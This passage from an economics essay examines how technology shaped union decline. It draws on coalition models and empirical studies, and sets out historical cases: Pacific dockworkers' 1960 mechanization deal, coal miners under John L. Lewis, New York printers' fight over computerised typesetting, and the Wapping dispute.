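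A tool that mainly helps weaker workers would not make the union more likely to break up if it changed only φ, which does not appear in the survival condition. At A = 1.25, raising φ from $40 to $50 would increase unskilled pay to $53.33 and leave skilled pay at $55. Skilled workers would be upset only if they minded earning nearly the same as everyone else, which the model does not account for.

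### Whether the skilled were the ones who left

*The Surprising Impacts of Unionization* (2021) comes closest to a direct test. Frandsen matched American workers to their employers and compared workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. After a union victory, older and higher-paid workers left and younger workers joined or stayed, as the model predicts, though some of the older workers may have left for reasons unrelated to pay. Farber and colleagues point out that close elections are a poor guide to unions in general, since most union workplaces organised long ago and most elections are not close. Workers who expect to gain a lot from a union tend to vote for it by a wide margin.

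Evidence from Brazil supports the idea of a fragile coalition. A 2017 law there made workers' payments to unions voluntary, and union revenue fell by 90%. Derenoncourt and colleagues found that workers' support then fell for high-premium unions that had bargained much better terms for one group than for another.

The long-run American record is harder to reconcile with the model. If skilled workers had been leaving, union members should have become less educated relative to everyone else, but Farber and colleagues found the reverse. Around 1960, someone with an extra year of schooling was about five percentage points less likely to live in a union household. By 2000 the difference had disappeared, and people with more schooling have since become slightly more likely to live in one. The growth of public-sector unions, which include many teachers, doesn't explain this trend, because it is the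 same when public employees are excluded.

The pay advantage of union households also stayed between 10% and 20% as membership collapsed, whereas in the model it falls to zero before the union fails. The version with training fits slightly better, since unskilled workers still have a $3.20 advantage when the union breaks up. Farber and colleagues call the steady advantage a puzzle and suggest that unions with little to offer may lose their members, which would leave only unions whose members are well paid.

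In *A Joint Theory of Polarization and Deunionization*, Föll and Hartmann argue that the 2001 model gets the education of union members wrong, and propose that low-paid workers are the ones who break up the coalition. In their account, computers replace routine work done by middle-paid workers, such as clerks and machine operators. Demand rises for manual workers such as janitors, who can now do better alone than under a pay scale that favours the middle, so they vote against the union. In their simulation, American union membership falls by 18 points between 1977 and 2005, compared with 16 points in the data.

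In their account, the highly skilled could not have caused the decline, because professionals had a legal right to stay out of mixed unions and so few were in them to begin with. According to Farber and colleagues' figures, 5.3% of college graduates in private jobs belonged to a union between 1973 and 2016, compared with 39.7% of those in public jobs. One possible reason for the gap, according to the model, is that teachers have few private employers bidding for their skills and so face a low A. Another is that public employers tend to resist unions less.

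Dinlersoz and Greenwood (2012), in *The Rise and Fall of Unions in the U.S.*, leave skilled workers out of the union and use technology to explain both the growth and the decline of unions. Union membership among private-sector workers outside farming rose from about 7% in 1900 to roughly 40% at mid-century, then fell back to 7% by 2000. They attribute the rise to the assembly line. In a sample of Detroit metalworking shops in 1891, 39% of the workers were skilled mechanics. At Ford in 1913, mechanics and their subforemen made up 2%, and most of the rest operated machines they could quickly learn to use. These workers were productive and interchangeable, which made them worth organising and easy to organise under a single wage. From the 1950s, computer-controlled machines began to replace them.

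In Dinlersoz and Greenwood's model, a union chooses a wage and how many firms to organise, starting with the most productive, and has to recover the cost of organising through dues. The simulation tracks membership across the century well, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Dinlersoz and Greenwood chose the path of technology to match membership in 1910, 1955 and 2000.

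Their statistical evidence is more independent. Using data on 59 industries from 1983 to 1999, they measured technical progress by how much the price of equipment and software fell. Where that price fell 10% more, union membership fell 2% to 4% more, after allowing for trade, part-time work and the movement of people to the South and West. The average fall in price would have reduced membership from 23% of an industry's workers to between 18% and 19%. Actual membership in 1999 was about 15%, so technology accounts for roughly half of the decline.

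This finding doesn't show which mechanism was at work. An industry that buys cheaper software could lose union members because skilled workers leave for better jobs, because it needs fewer unskilled workers, or because clerks lose their jobs. The difference matters to a worker considering a union, because higher pay for skilled members would not bring back members whose work has gone.

### Other explanations for the decline

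Many accounts of union decline emphasise the law and employers. British governments under Margaret Thatcher restricted unions, and President Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that British membership probably started to fall just before Thatcher took office, and that American unions were already organising less before the controllers' strike. They also note that wage inequality began to rise before overall membership fell in the United States, Britain and Canada. The American part of that argument is weak because their model describes private firms, and private-sector membership in the United States had been falling since the 1950s, about two decades before inequality began to rise sharply.

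Employers resisted unions long before 1981. Aizawa and colleagues describe firms that hire consultants to talk workers out of unionising, and others that illegally threaten them. Their estimates suggest that non-union firms also hire fewer low-skilled workers than they otherwise would, because these workers are more likely to vote for a union. Acemoglu and colleagues raise the possibility that managers install technology that favours skilled workers to keep unions out. If they do, technology and employer opposition are not separate causes.

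A third explanation is that jobs moved from factories, where unions were strong, to services, where organising costs more. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies of both countries which found that this shift explains only part of the fall. Changes within industries also matter. In Britain, a sizeable share of the decline came from old union plants closing and new ones opening without a union, which lowers membership even if no member quits.

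Competition between firms could have a similar effect by removing the profits that unions used to share. In the insurer example, a union that could offer skilled handlers part of a $10 profit would lose that ability if a cheaper rival forced the insurer to cut its prices. Dinlersoz and Greenwood measured competition by the number of workplaces per person and got mixed results, but this is a crude proxy.

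Aizawa and colleagues fitted one model to the American economy in the 1950s and today to estimate the causes of union decline. They attribute about 32% of the fall between 1955 and 2019 to technology, 15% to the expansion of public health insurance and 7% to right-to-work laws, which let workers covered by a union contract refuse to pay for it. Nearly half of the decline is left to other causes. Dinlersoz and Greenwood's figures imply a larger role for technology, at half of the decline, but the two studies cover different periods and measure technology differently.

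## Historical cases: dockworkers and coal miners who sold their work rules

Within about ten years of each other, American coal miners and Pacific coast dockworkers agreed to let employers bring in machines in return for money. The written terms were similar, but the coal industry shed more than half its workforce in a decade, while no fully registered dockworker lost his job to a machine. The dock agreement closely matches the bargain that McDonald and Solow recommended, in which the two sides settle pay and employment together.

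### Why the docks had so many rules

Before 1934, most of the longshoremen who loaded and unloaded ships on the Pacific coast were casual workers, because a ship needed a large crew for only a few days. Contractors hired each morning from a crowd at the pier. Kagan (1989), in *How Much Does Law Matter?*, compared American ports with Rotterdam and found much the same early history in both: good hourly pay, poor yearly earnings, and men who worked to exhaustion because others in the crowd were ready to replace them. If longshoremen at one American port went on strike, shipping lines could send their ships to another.

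An 83-day strike along the coast in 1934 changed this. President Roosevelt appointed a board, which ordered one agreement for the whole coast and a hiring hall in each large port, where a dispatcher chosen by the union handed out jobs in rotation. In 1937 the Pacific longshoremen left their old East Coast union and formed the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, an Australian-born Marxist. Employers could no longer play one port against another, and the men used their new strength often. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, counts more than 20 major port strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages between 1934 and 1948.

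Many of these fights were about work rules. The men won a 2,100-pound limit on each sling load, the cargo a ship's hoist lifts at one time. Eight men were assigned to each hold, and Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes them dividing the day so that four drank coffee and played cards while the other four worked. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be moved to another pallet on the dock before it could go aboard.

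Kagan suspects that American law helped to produce these rules. Dutch dockworkers who found no work on a given day drew state-subsidised benefits, and their unions asked for fairly mild restrictions. Congress left casual workers such as longshoremen out of unemployment insurance, so the ILWU spread the available work over more men. If he is right, the second crew in the hold was a very expensive form of unemployment insurance, since the shipping line paid eight men for the work of four. An employer could therefore offer to guarantee the men's income in exchange for the rules, which would cost far less than keeping them.

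### The bargain of 1960

By 1957 the union's leaders had their own reasons to make a deal. Trucks and railways were taking the coastal cargo, and the leaders feared that the government might impose something worse. According to Keesling, they decided informally to let employers "buy out the property rights" that registered men held in the rules.

The first trade, in 1959, was small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund over one year and to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, apart from normal attrition. In return, they could introduce labour-saving devices but not yet cut the size of gangs.

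The full agreement, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA)'s *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), followed on 18 October 1960. The PMA bargains for the coast's shipping lines and port contractors.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sling loads | 2,100 pounds for many goods | The old limit only where men built loads by hand in the old way; otherwise whatever the employer ordered within safe limits |
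| Men in the hold | Eight | Four if machines stowed the cargo, six to unload by hand, eight to load by hand |
| Goods on pallets | Unpacked and repacked on the dock | Straight from truck to ship |

Employers also gained control of new methods. If the two sides could not agree on how many men a new operation needed, the employer could apply its own figure, and the men had to keep working while an arbitrator decided. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", meaning an onerous workload on the individual worker. Extra output from machines did not count as speed-up. The union also kept a clause reserving the sorting, stacking and moving of cargo on the dock for longshoremen.

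The PMA's members promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, which with the 1959 money came to $29 million. About $3 million a year was for retirement, death and disability benefits, and $2 million was for a pay guarantee. A fully registered man whose work fell below 35 hours a week because of mechanisation, but not because of a slump in trade, would receive the difference. A man who retired at 65 after 25 years' service got $7,920, and one who left at 62 could draw the same sum in instalments until his pension began. The settlement also prohibited layoffs caused by higher productivity.

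The agreement capped the employers' risk. If $5 million a year did not cover the promised benefits, the benefits would shrink. Each day of a coast-wide stoppage in breach of the agreement would also cut the employers' payments by up to $13,650, about one day's share of the annual sum.

So the registered men secured protection for themselves by giving up rules that protected jobs. Someone who would have been hired for the second crew in 1963 got nothing, because that job no longer existed.

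### Who gained, and how much

Paul Hartman, an economist who studied the agreement in a 1969 book, considered dropping the rules the most important source of higher output per hour in the early years. Keesling reports his estimate as a rise of about 20% by 1963 and 32% by 1964, while Kagan reports it as about 30% within two years, after allowing for changes in technology and cargo.

Containers brought much larger gains. These steel boxes go from factory to ship without anyone unpacking them. Pacific ports handled 494,000 tons of containerised cargo in 1960 and 8.7 million in 1970. By Keesling's figures, a ton took about 1.2 hours of longshore labour in 1960 and 0.21 in 1977. The hourly cost of that labour rose from $4.13 to $15.53 over the same period, but the labour cost per ton fell from $4.94 to $3.31, even before adjusting for inflation. Keesling warns that such measures are crude because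 the mix of cargo changed.

Estimates of what employers saved between 1960 and 1966 also vary. Carlsson, a critic of the deal, puts the saving at about $200 million but gives no source. Keesling cites an estimate of a $120 million net gain. By these estimates, employers gained between four and seven dollars for each dollar in the fund. That looks like a poor deal for the men, although they also got wage increases, and nobody in 1960 knew how much cargo was coming.

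The guarantee cost so little because war shipments to Vietnam and growing trade with Asia filled the ports with cargo, and average hours never fell below 35 a week. By 1966 the fund had a surplus of $13 million. The union paid about $1,223 of it to each of 8,726 longshoremen and gave registered clerks a share too.

Employers could now order heavier loads at the same wage, so they had little reason to buy forklifts. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, reports that the accident rate rose 20% in the first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. In 1963 the union began to demand more machines. According to Marc Levinson's history of the container, as retold in Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023), the shipping lines hesitated, the ILWU filed grievances, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and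 winches. The union had come to see some machines as a way to protect its members from physical strain.

### The men below the line

Only "fully registered" men, known as A men, had a claim on the fund, although the cargo that other men moved also helped to pay for its bonuses. The union and the PMA created a second tier, the B men, at about the time they were negotiating the agreement. B men took the jobs that A men had passed over, often the heaviest ones, deep in the hold. They paid dues but had no vote, and at meetings of the San Francisco branch they sat in a separate part of the balcony. Casual workers ranked below them and got no regular benefits.

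In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the San Francisco docks after secret proceedings, without telling them the charges. More than 80% of them were Black. Weir was one of the 82, and his account is hostile. Lim, in *Battles of the 'B' Longshoremen*, also concludes that they lost their jobs without just cause, and follows their 17-year legal fight against both the employers and the union.

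American law had made the ILWU the only body that could bargain for these men, and the men it protected had an interest in keeping the protected group small, because a fixed sum gives each person more when fewer share it. The second tier also gave employers a flexible supply of labour, which was part of what they wanted from the deal. Some B men eventually moved up, but they had started on worse terms than the men ahead of them.

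Some A men also disliked the agreement. Carlsson says more than a third of those voting opposed it. Eric Hoffer, a well-known writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, argued that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited. In 1966, 42% voted against the renewal contract, and it lost in Seattle, Portland, Tacoma and the port of Los Angeles.

### Why 15,000 men struck in 1971

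The 1966 contract raised wages by 90 cents an hour over its term and increased the retirement payment to $13,000. It dropped the pay guarantee, which had never been needed. That year the longshoremen worked 26.7 million hours, the most in any year between 1960 and 1977. By 1970, with the guarantee gone, their hours had fallen to 19.7 million.

The container also moved work off the docks, because any warehouse could pack small shippers' goods into containers. Many warehouses employed members of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, at lower cost to the shipper. In 1969 the ILWU won a clause giving its members the packing work if it was done on or near the docks, but the two unions kept fighting over it.

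The third grievance concerned skilled men. The new cranes were expensive, and employers wanted what they called "steady men", operators who knew their equipment and came to the same terminal every day. Boyden writes in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* that steady men worked long hours for high earnings, while most men who went through the hiring hall were down to three days a week. Rotation had spread work evenly among longshoremen, much as a compressed pay scale evens out wages, and employers were now taking the skilled men out of the rotation.

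In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, skilled men accept a good offer. Boyden says that during a court-ordered return to work in Los Angeles, 350 of about 400 steady men refused to report to their regular jobs and asked the hall to dispatch them on the same terms as everyone else. He sympathised with the strikers and may overstate how spontaneous the refusal was, since a steady man who ignored his colleagues had to go on working beside them. Still, the men were turning down money, which the model does not account for.

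The strike began on 1 July 1971 and closed the Pacific ports for 134 days in all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1974 *Wage Chronology* counts about 15,000 strikers; Boyden says 12,000. In October President Nixon obtained an injunction that sent the men back to work for 80 days. They walked out again in January, and Congress was passing a law to force arbitration when the two sides settled in February 1972.

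Employers withstood the strike better than they would have in the 1930s. The union had no strike fund, so its members kept loading military cargo to earn some money, which also kept many of the largest lines' ships sailing at a profit. Longshoremen in British Columbia worked under a separate contract and handled American goods, which then crossed the border by truck and rail. Boyden estimates that 230 ships were exposed to a strike on 23 December, just before the injunction ran out. The union extended the contract, and 47 ships were exposed when it struck on 17 January. Boyden blames Bridges for poor leadership, while Johnston, in an article on the strike, stresses that the union had little leverage and few allies.

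The men did win back a pay guarantee, and on better terms. It covered 36 hours a week for A men and 18 for B men, whatever had caused the lack of work. Employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year. Most of the men's other gains were soon reduced or lost. A federal pay board cut the first wage increase from 72 cents an hour to 42. In May a judge struck down the settlement's tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports. Employers kept their steady men but could use each one for no more than 22 days a month. The next contract, in 1973, ruled out any cut in the registered workforce except through attrition.

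Lincoln Fairley, a former ILWU research director who helped negotiate the 1960 agreement, concluded in a 1979 book on its results that membership had declined but "no one has been laid off". He had reason to defend his own work, but the statistics are consistent with his account. The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics credits joint limits on hiring with easing the impact on regular workers. Average yearly earnings of A men rose 90%, from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, while consumer prices rose by a little over half.

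The loss therefore fell on people who never got onto the register. By the 1980s a place on it was very valuable. Kagan puts the basic longshore wage at 25% above the manufacturing average in 1960 and 77% above it in 1986.

### Coal: the same trade without the guarantee

John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers from 1920 to 1960, preferred an industry of fewer, well-paid miners to one of many poor ones. In 1950, after years of national strikes, he signed a contract that left the large soft-coal companies free to mechanise. The basic wage rose to $14.75 a day and passed $24 by the end of the decade. The companies also paid a royalty of 30 cents a ton, later 40, into a fund for health care and pensions.

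The federal Bureau of Mines counted about 416,000 soft-coal miners in 1950 and 169,000 in 1960. Output per miner per day rose from just under 7 tons to almost 13. Sales also shrank because railways switched to diesel and households to oil and gas, and annual output fell from 516 million tons to 416 million. If output per miner had not changed, that fall of a fifth would have eliminated about 80,000 jobs. Roughly two-thirds of the job losses therefore came from higher output per miner.

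Unlike the longshoremen's contract, the coal contract had no ban on layoffs and no weekly guarantee. It protected the pay rate and, for as long as the fund had money, retired miners. A miner laid off at 45 had neither a wage nor a pension. In 1960 the fund's trustees withdrew health cards from miners who had been out of work for more than a year. In 1961 they cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75, and they soon gave up the hospitals the fund had built in Appalachia. Many families left for factory cities such as Detroit and Cleveland. West Virginia's population fell by 7% during the 1950s, while the country's grew by more than 18%.

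Poor management made the coal fund's problems worse. In *Blankenship v. Boyle* (1971), a federal judge found that the fund had kept tens of millions of dollars in a union-controlled bank without earning interest. Even with better managers, the fund would have faced a shrinking base, because it relied on a charge per ton and coal tonnage fell just as the union needed money for the miners whose jobs it had agreed to give up. The dock fund also relied on a charge per ton, but the cargo that longshoremen handled almost tripled between 1960 and 1977.

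Weir compared the two deals in 1967 and called the harm to workers from both staggering. He had a case about the B men, but an A man on the docks that year still had his job, a higher wage and the prospect of a bonus, while the equivalent miner had about a two-in-five chance of still being in the industry ten years after Lewis signed. Part of that difference came from the layoff ban and the attrition rule, which growing trade made affordable.

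### The docks since then

The Pacific longshoremen sold more of their work rules in later contracts. In 2002, after a ten-day lockout and another federal injunction, employers won the right to use scanners, remote cameras and software that sent cargo lists directly to terminals. Union clerks had been retyping the lists, and hundreds of their jobs were expected to disappear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. In return, the union won a large increase in pensions, which Labor Notes' *Longshore Union Calls It a Win* put at almost 60%, and a guarantee that the existing clerks would have work on the docks until they retired. As in 1960, the deal protected current workers but did not preserve their posts after they left. A 2008 contract let employers build terminals with robotic equipment, and several in Los Angeles and Long Beach have done so.

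The pay guarantee still exists. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025), an employers' fact sheet, lists it as protection for registered workers who have fewer job opportunities because of technology. The union has also secured the work of maintaining and repairing present and future cargo equipment, and some of its members now do it for a living.

On the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) has insisted on limits on the machines themselves. In October 2024 it struck for three days, its first strike across both coasts since 1977. The six-year contract it signed in March 2025 raises basic pay by about 62%, from $39 an hour to $63. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may bring in partly automated equipment, but they must agree on staffing with the union.

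Much of the trade press thinks the ILA is wrong to oppose automation. AJOT's *Is the ILA wrong about automation* presents Bridges as the far-sighted alternative and credits his agreement with the growth of the Pacific ports. The case for automation now is less clear than the case for the container was. A container crane replaced gangs of men at once, whereas an automated yard mostly replaces drivers, at a very high capital cost. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the ten largest American container ports all used some automation, and that its effects had been mixed. If the savings are small, a union has less to claim a share of, and a ban costs employers less than it would have in 1960.

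### Where the leverage came from

American longshoremen worked at a point that cargo could not easily bypass. Kagan compares Rotterdam with the Pacific coast, where containers arrived at about the same time and cut labour just as much. A container gang had about 10 men in Rotterdam in 1987 and 18 in Oakland, and American charges for handling a container were about 25% higher. Dutch dockworkers earned roughly what Dutch factory workers did, while the ILWU's members earned far more than American factory workers. Kagan attributes this partly to Dutch labour law, which pushes unions towards equal pay across industries and gives every worker better benefits, but more to geography. If Rotterdam is too expensive, cargo for Germany can go through Antwerp or Hamburg, which have other unions, while cargo for Denver has to cross an American dock. When the dockworkers and Communist city government of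 Genoa refused container cranes for years, the containers went to Livorno and Marseilles.

This advantage can erode. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2023), which drew on a panel from the union, the employers and the ports, found general agreement that Los Angeles and Long Beach face more competition for cargo that could enter through other ports. Coal miners never had a comparable advantage, because their customers could buy oil.

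The closed register also mattered because it kept the number of claimants small and let the workforce shrink through attrition instead of layoffs. Employers could not bypass it, since every terminal on the coast hired through the same hall. Growing trade then kept the registered men busy while the old jobs vanished. In the terms of the insurer example, employers had a very poor outside option as long as they had no substitute for the dock workforce, and they were keen to pay for labour peace while they were investing in ships and cranes.

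It is hard to tell how much each of these conditions contributed from two cases remembered for well-known leaders and the deals they signed. Unions that had nothing to sell, or whose ports closed, left no such agreements for historians to study. The East Coast provides a partial check, because the ILA fought the employers there with repeated strikes through the 1960s and kept larger gangs. The number of longshoremen fell by 35% on the East Coast during the decade and by 10% on the Pacific coast, which seems to favour Bridges's strategy. But Asian trade was increasing business at the Pacific ports in those years, so his strategy cannot explain the whole difference. The pay gap between the coasts hardly moved, with day-shift earnings $1.62 higher in the West in 1960 and $1.72 higher in 1970. Boyden claims that the ILA's strikes set the pattern for wages in the West. If so, the western union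 owed part of what it gained to strikes by a union that had refused to sell its work rules.

A lesser-known case is that of the screwmen of New Orleans, skilled workers who packed cotton into ships' holds with huge hand screws in the late nineteenth century. They had two strong unions, one Black and one white. Around the First World War, a high-powered press arrived that unskilled workers could run. Kagan reports that the screwmen's unions made employers put their members on the new machines at the old skilled rate per bale, though the presses stowed cotton much faster.

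## Historical cases: printers, a skilled craft facing computers

Newspaper printers made sure that their own members ran the Linotype, the typesetting machine of the 1880s, much as the New Orleans screwmen did with the cotton press. When computerised typesetting arrived some 70 years later, New York's printers tried the same approach and held off the new technology for more than a decade. They lost control of the work once a typist with a few months' training could do it. *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft* (Wallace and Kalleberg, 1982) describes printers as the model of the skilled manual craftsman. They are the closest precedent for well-paid workers whose skill a machine can replace.

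### How printers controlled the composing room

For about four centuries, printers picked out metal type by hand, one letter at a time. With the Linotype, an operator pressed keys to drop small brass moulds into a row, and the machine filled the row with molten lead to cast a whole line of type at once. Other printers in the composing room then fitted the lines, headlines and advertisements into a metal frame for each page. New York's printers served a six-year apprenticeship to learn these skills.

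Printers from 14 cities founded the International Typographical Union (ITU) in 1852, and it later benefited from the Linotype. The machine created jobs because faster typesetting let newspapers print more pages, according to *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003), a history in the magazine of the postal workers' union APWU. In Dowrick and Spencer's terms, business grew faster than output per worker. For nearly a century afterwards, daily papers typically employed as many printers as reporters and editors.

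The union also decided who worked. At each newspaper the printers elected a chairman, and anyone with a union card could put their name on a board as available. The chairman hired substitutes from the top of the list, and the paper had to offer any permanent job that opened, called a "situation", to the first person on it. In New York even the foremen belonged to the union. In her memoir *Recalling the ITU*, Kerth (2024), who worked as a printer in several cities in the 1960s, describes older colleagues teaching her to keep a steady pace that they could match. Printers who had built up overtime had to give it to a substitute who needed a day's work. Fast young printers lost some income under these rules but would benefit from them when they became old and slow, so the rules worked like the insurance in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

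Some rules created unnecessary work. When an advertisement arrived with its type already set, printers had the right to set it again. They then melted down the new type, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019). According to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012), such practices cost New York's publishers $1.2 million a year.

### Holding off the new machines

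Two techniques threatened the printers after the Second World War. In teletypesetting, a typist punched holes in a paper tape, which then drove a typesetting machine automatically. From the early 1950s, news agencies sold stories on tape that a newspaper could feed straight into its machines, so its own printers did not have to set them. Photocomposition replaced metal type with text produced on film or paper.

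At the Oakland Tribune, the Linotype operators declined to learn the tape machine, so the paper won the right to train people off the street. In 1962 it hired Kerth, a former typist, who reached the required speed within a couple of months. The union then admitted her at the full rate, so she could not undercut the Linotype operators' wages but could still replace them.

The New York local, nicknamed "Big Six", conceded less. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) shows that the local first insisted on having its members run any new equipment, then attached rules that removed most of the saving. Until 1955 no daily newspaper composing room in New York used teletypesetting, although about 3,000 of the machines were running elsewhere in the country. A 1961 citywide contract required a paper to train twice as many operators as it needed, on full union pay, in a 70-week course. By 1962, only papers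 that also printed editions outside New York had found this worth doing.

The publishers also wanted to set share prices and other financial tables from news-agency tape. Bertram Powers, a former Linotype operator who became president of Big Six in 1961, wanted higher pay, shorter hours and a contract that expired at the same time as those of the other newspaper unions. On 8 December 1962 his members struck four papers, and the owners of the others locked out their staff. The stoppage lasted 114 days and involved about 17,000 employees, including reporters, drivers and office boys.

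The strike lasted so long partly because both sides could afford to wait. All the papers except the Daily News had strike insurance, according to Freeman's *Working-Class New York*, and ITU members across the country voted to give up 3% of their earnings to pay the strikers. Just before the walkout, Powers was asking for $38 a week more and the publishers were offering $9.20. They settled on a raise of $12.63 and a shorter working week. The publishers could use tape for only two-thirds of the material they had wanted to set with it, and they promised the unions a share of the savings without saying how large.

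In 1965 Big Six gained a veto over any new automated equipment. The publishers also agreed to pay all their direct savings from news-agency tape into a union fund, which left them little reason to use it. When the New York Post tried to install a computer that year, Powers asked for half of the wage savings. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, said her paper was too weak financially to pay this and gave up the computer.

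If a union takes half of the wage savings from a new machine, a worthwhile investment can become unprofitable for the employer. Suppose a computer costs a newspaper $60,000 a year and saves $100,000 in wages. The net gain is $40,000, but the newspaper keeps only $50,000 of the savings and loses $10,000 a year. This is the hold-up problem that Grout modelled. Powers could have asked for half of the net gain instead, which would have given each side $20,000.

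The veto also did not protect printers when a paper closed. In 1966 three struggling dailies merged, and Powers accepted the loss of 400 printers' jobs in return for eight weeks' severance pay instead of three. Time put the severance bill at $512,000, or about $1,280 per printer. The merged paper shut the following year, leaving three of the seven dailies that New York had in 1962. In 1968 the Long Island Star-Journal warned that it would go out of business unless it could automate. Big Six refused and struck the paper, which never reopened. The printers were not the only cause of these closures, since television was taking advertising from newspapers throughout these years, but they had made weak papers more expensive to run.

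Other newspaper workers had more to fear from closures than printers did. In 1965 Time noted that printers could move to commercial print shops, while journalists would have a much harder time finding work. Because printers had better job prospects elsewhere, they could risk closures that would also put their colleagues out of work.

Parker argues that a union's make-up determines how it responds to automation. A single-craft union resists because automation threatens all its members, while a union of many occupations also includes workers who stand to gain. He contrasts Big Six with the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, whose leaders welcomed automation in the 1950s and asked for retraining, severance pay and attrition. The comparison is uneven because a federation mostly lobbies and issues policy while its member unions negotiate the contracts. Still, the theory fits New York,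 where the reporters' union worried that the printers' resistance would close papers.

### The bargain of 1974

By 1973 the publishers were determined to end the veto, and the Daily News had begun training people outside the union on photocomposition machines. That September Powers disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show, where a salesman told him that one of the new machines would make union printers unnecessary.

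Big Six had often slowed papers down by holding union meetings in the composing room during working hours. At The Times in 1970, these meetings took up 17 hours of each day. When the union held such meetings at the Daily News in spring 1974, the managers set the paper on their new machines. Powers crumpled the first metal plate made that way, the police arrested him, and his members walked out. This time the other unions crossed the picket line, and the News kept publishing. The strike collapsed after 16 days.

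In July the union signed an eleven-year contract with The Times and the Daily News, and a nearly identical one with the Post a month later. The contracts let the publishers automate as they liked. In return, the publishers improved pensions, offered up to $15,000 to printers who retired early and promised the rest a job for life, even if the two sides never signed another contract. The promise covered 1,785 regular printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at The Times. Time's *New York Goes Modern* describes the members voting with white and black marbles.

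| Year | What members voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Rules allowing some tape, first vote | 317 | 474 |
| 1961 | The same contract, second vote | 3,798 | 3,548 |
| 1963 | Settlement of the 114-day strike, first vote | 1,557 | 1,621 |
| 1963 | The settlement, second vote | 2,562 | 1,763 |
| 1965 | Veto over new equipment | 442 | 28 |
| 1970 | Keeping the veto | 293 | 8 |
| 1974 | Free automation with jobs for life | 1,009 | 41 |

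Parker reads these votes as evidence that members cared more about their own employment than about the machines or the survival of the union. Before 1974 they had resisted even small steps towards automation, but 96% of them approved unlimited automation once it came with a job guarantee. They had also just lost a strike, so some may have voted yes because they expected a worse offer next time.

The publishers had three reasons to pay so much even though the News could print without the printers. The Times took another four years to convert fully, and a fight over each step would have delayed it, just as the claims handlers in the insurer example could hold up a new program. Most of the 1962 strikers were already in their forties during that strike, so a lifetime job in 1974 usually meant ten or fifteen years of wages. The eleven-year contract also gave the publishers time to earn back the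 cost of the equipment without facing new demands. If Powers had waited until every paper could print without the printers, he would probably have got much less.

### What happened to the guaranteed printers

The Times printed its last Linotype edition on 2 July 1978. Hochwald (1988), an anthropologist who studied the city's newspaper workers in *Cold Type*, watched printers there set type that month to show her how fast and accurately they could do it. They had all taken an eight-week course on the new equipment from instructors they scornfully called "typists". They kept their jobs and pay, but there were too many of them for the work, and they worried about the next system, which would let editors lay out whole pages on a screen.

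One of the youngest, Rudolph Stocker, had earned his permanent place in 1966. He became a proofreader and later made advertisements on a computer. Dunlap (2016) reports in *The Last Hot-Type Printer Puts Down His Tools* that when Stocker left The Times in May 2016, he was the last employee there with the guarantee. The guarantee had lasted 42 years for him and had survived the union that negotiated it by three decades.

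The Washington Post's printers also won a lifetime guarantee in 1974. The Post had about 1,000 printers filling some 700 permanent jobs. About a fifth of those in permanent jobs took a buyout when the contract began, which cut the total to about 800, and the paper offered further buyouts every two or three years. When the last Linotype page went to press in October 1980, about 500 printers remained, and they had learned to cut and paste strips of photographic text into pages. Buyouts and departures alone had shrunk the workforce by about 11% a year. The last printers accepted severance packages soon after their contract expired in late 2000.

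Like the longshore agreement of 1960, these contracts protected current workers but gave up the jobs themselves. New York's composing rooms stopped hiring printers, and much of the work passed to people in less skilled clerical jobs. ITU membership fell from 114,266 in 1968 to 77,148 in 1982 and about 45,000 in 1986, when the union merged into the Communications Workers of America. Freeman finds the same pattern in other New York unions in the 1950s and 1960s, from electricians to garment workers, which had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for the next generation.

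The printers might have kept more bargaining power by joining the Newspaper Guild, the union of reporters and office staff. In Horn and Wolinsky's theory, groups should unite once they can do each other's work, and reporters and clerks at keyboards were now doing the typesetters' work. The two unions discussed a merger from 1976, but the ITU's executive board rejected it in 1981. Hochwald traces the refusal to the printers' long history of running their own workplace and to their view of themselves as skilled men, unlike the women who typed. There was also bitterness from the 1960s, when each union had crossed the other's picket lines and helped to break its strikes.

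### Strikes against papers that could print without them

Printers on London's national newspapers had also controlled hiring for decades. Rupert Murdoch's company News International, which owned The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World, secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping, in east London, and staffed it with members of the electricians' union. When the print unions struck in January 1986, the company dismissed about 5,500 people. British law at the time gave strikers little protection if an employer dismissed all of them together. The company moved all four papers to Wapping almost at once. Journalists typed their articles straight into computers, and a road haulier carried the papers so railway workers could not block them. The pickets lasted about a year without stopping the papers, and the unions gave up in February 1987. Their members received redundancy money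 but did not get their jobs back.

Before the strike began, Murdoch had prepared to publish without the strikers, with a plant, a workforce and a means of delivery in place. In New York in 1974, only the Daily News had come close to that, and the union still had something to offer The Times.

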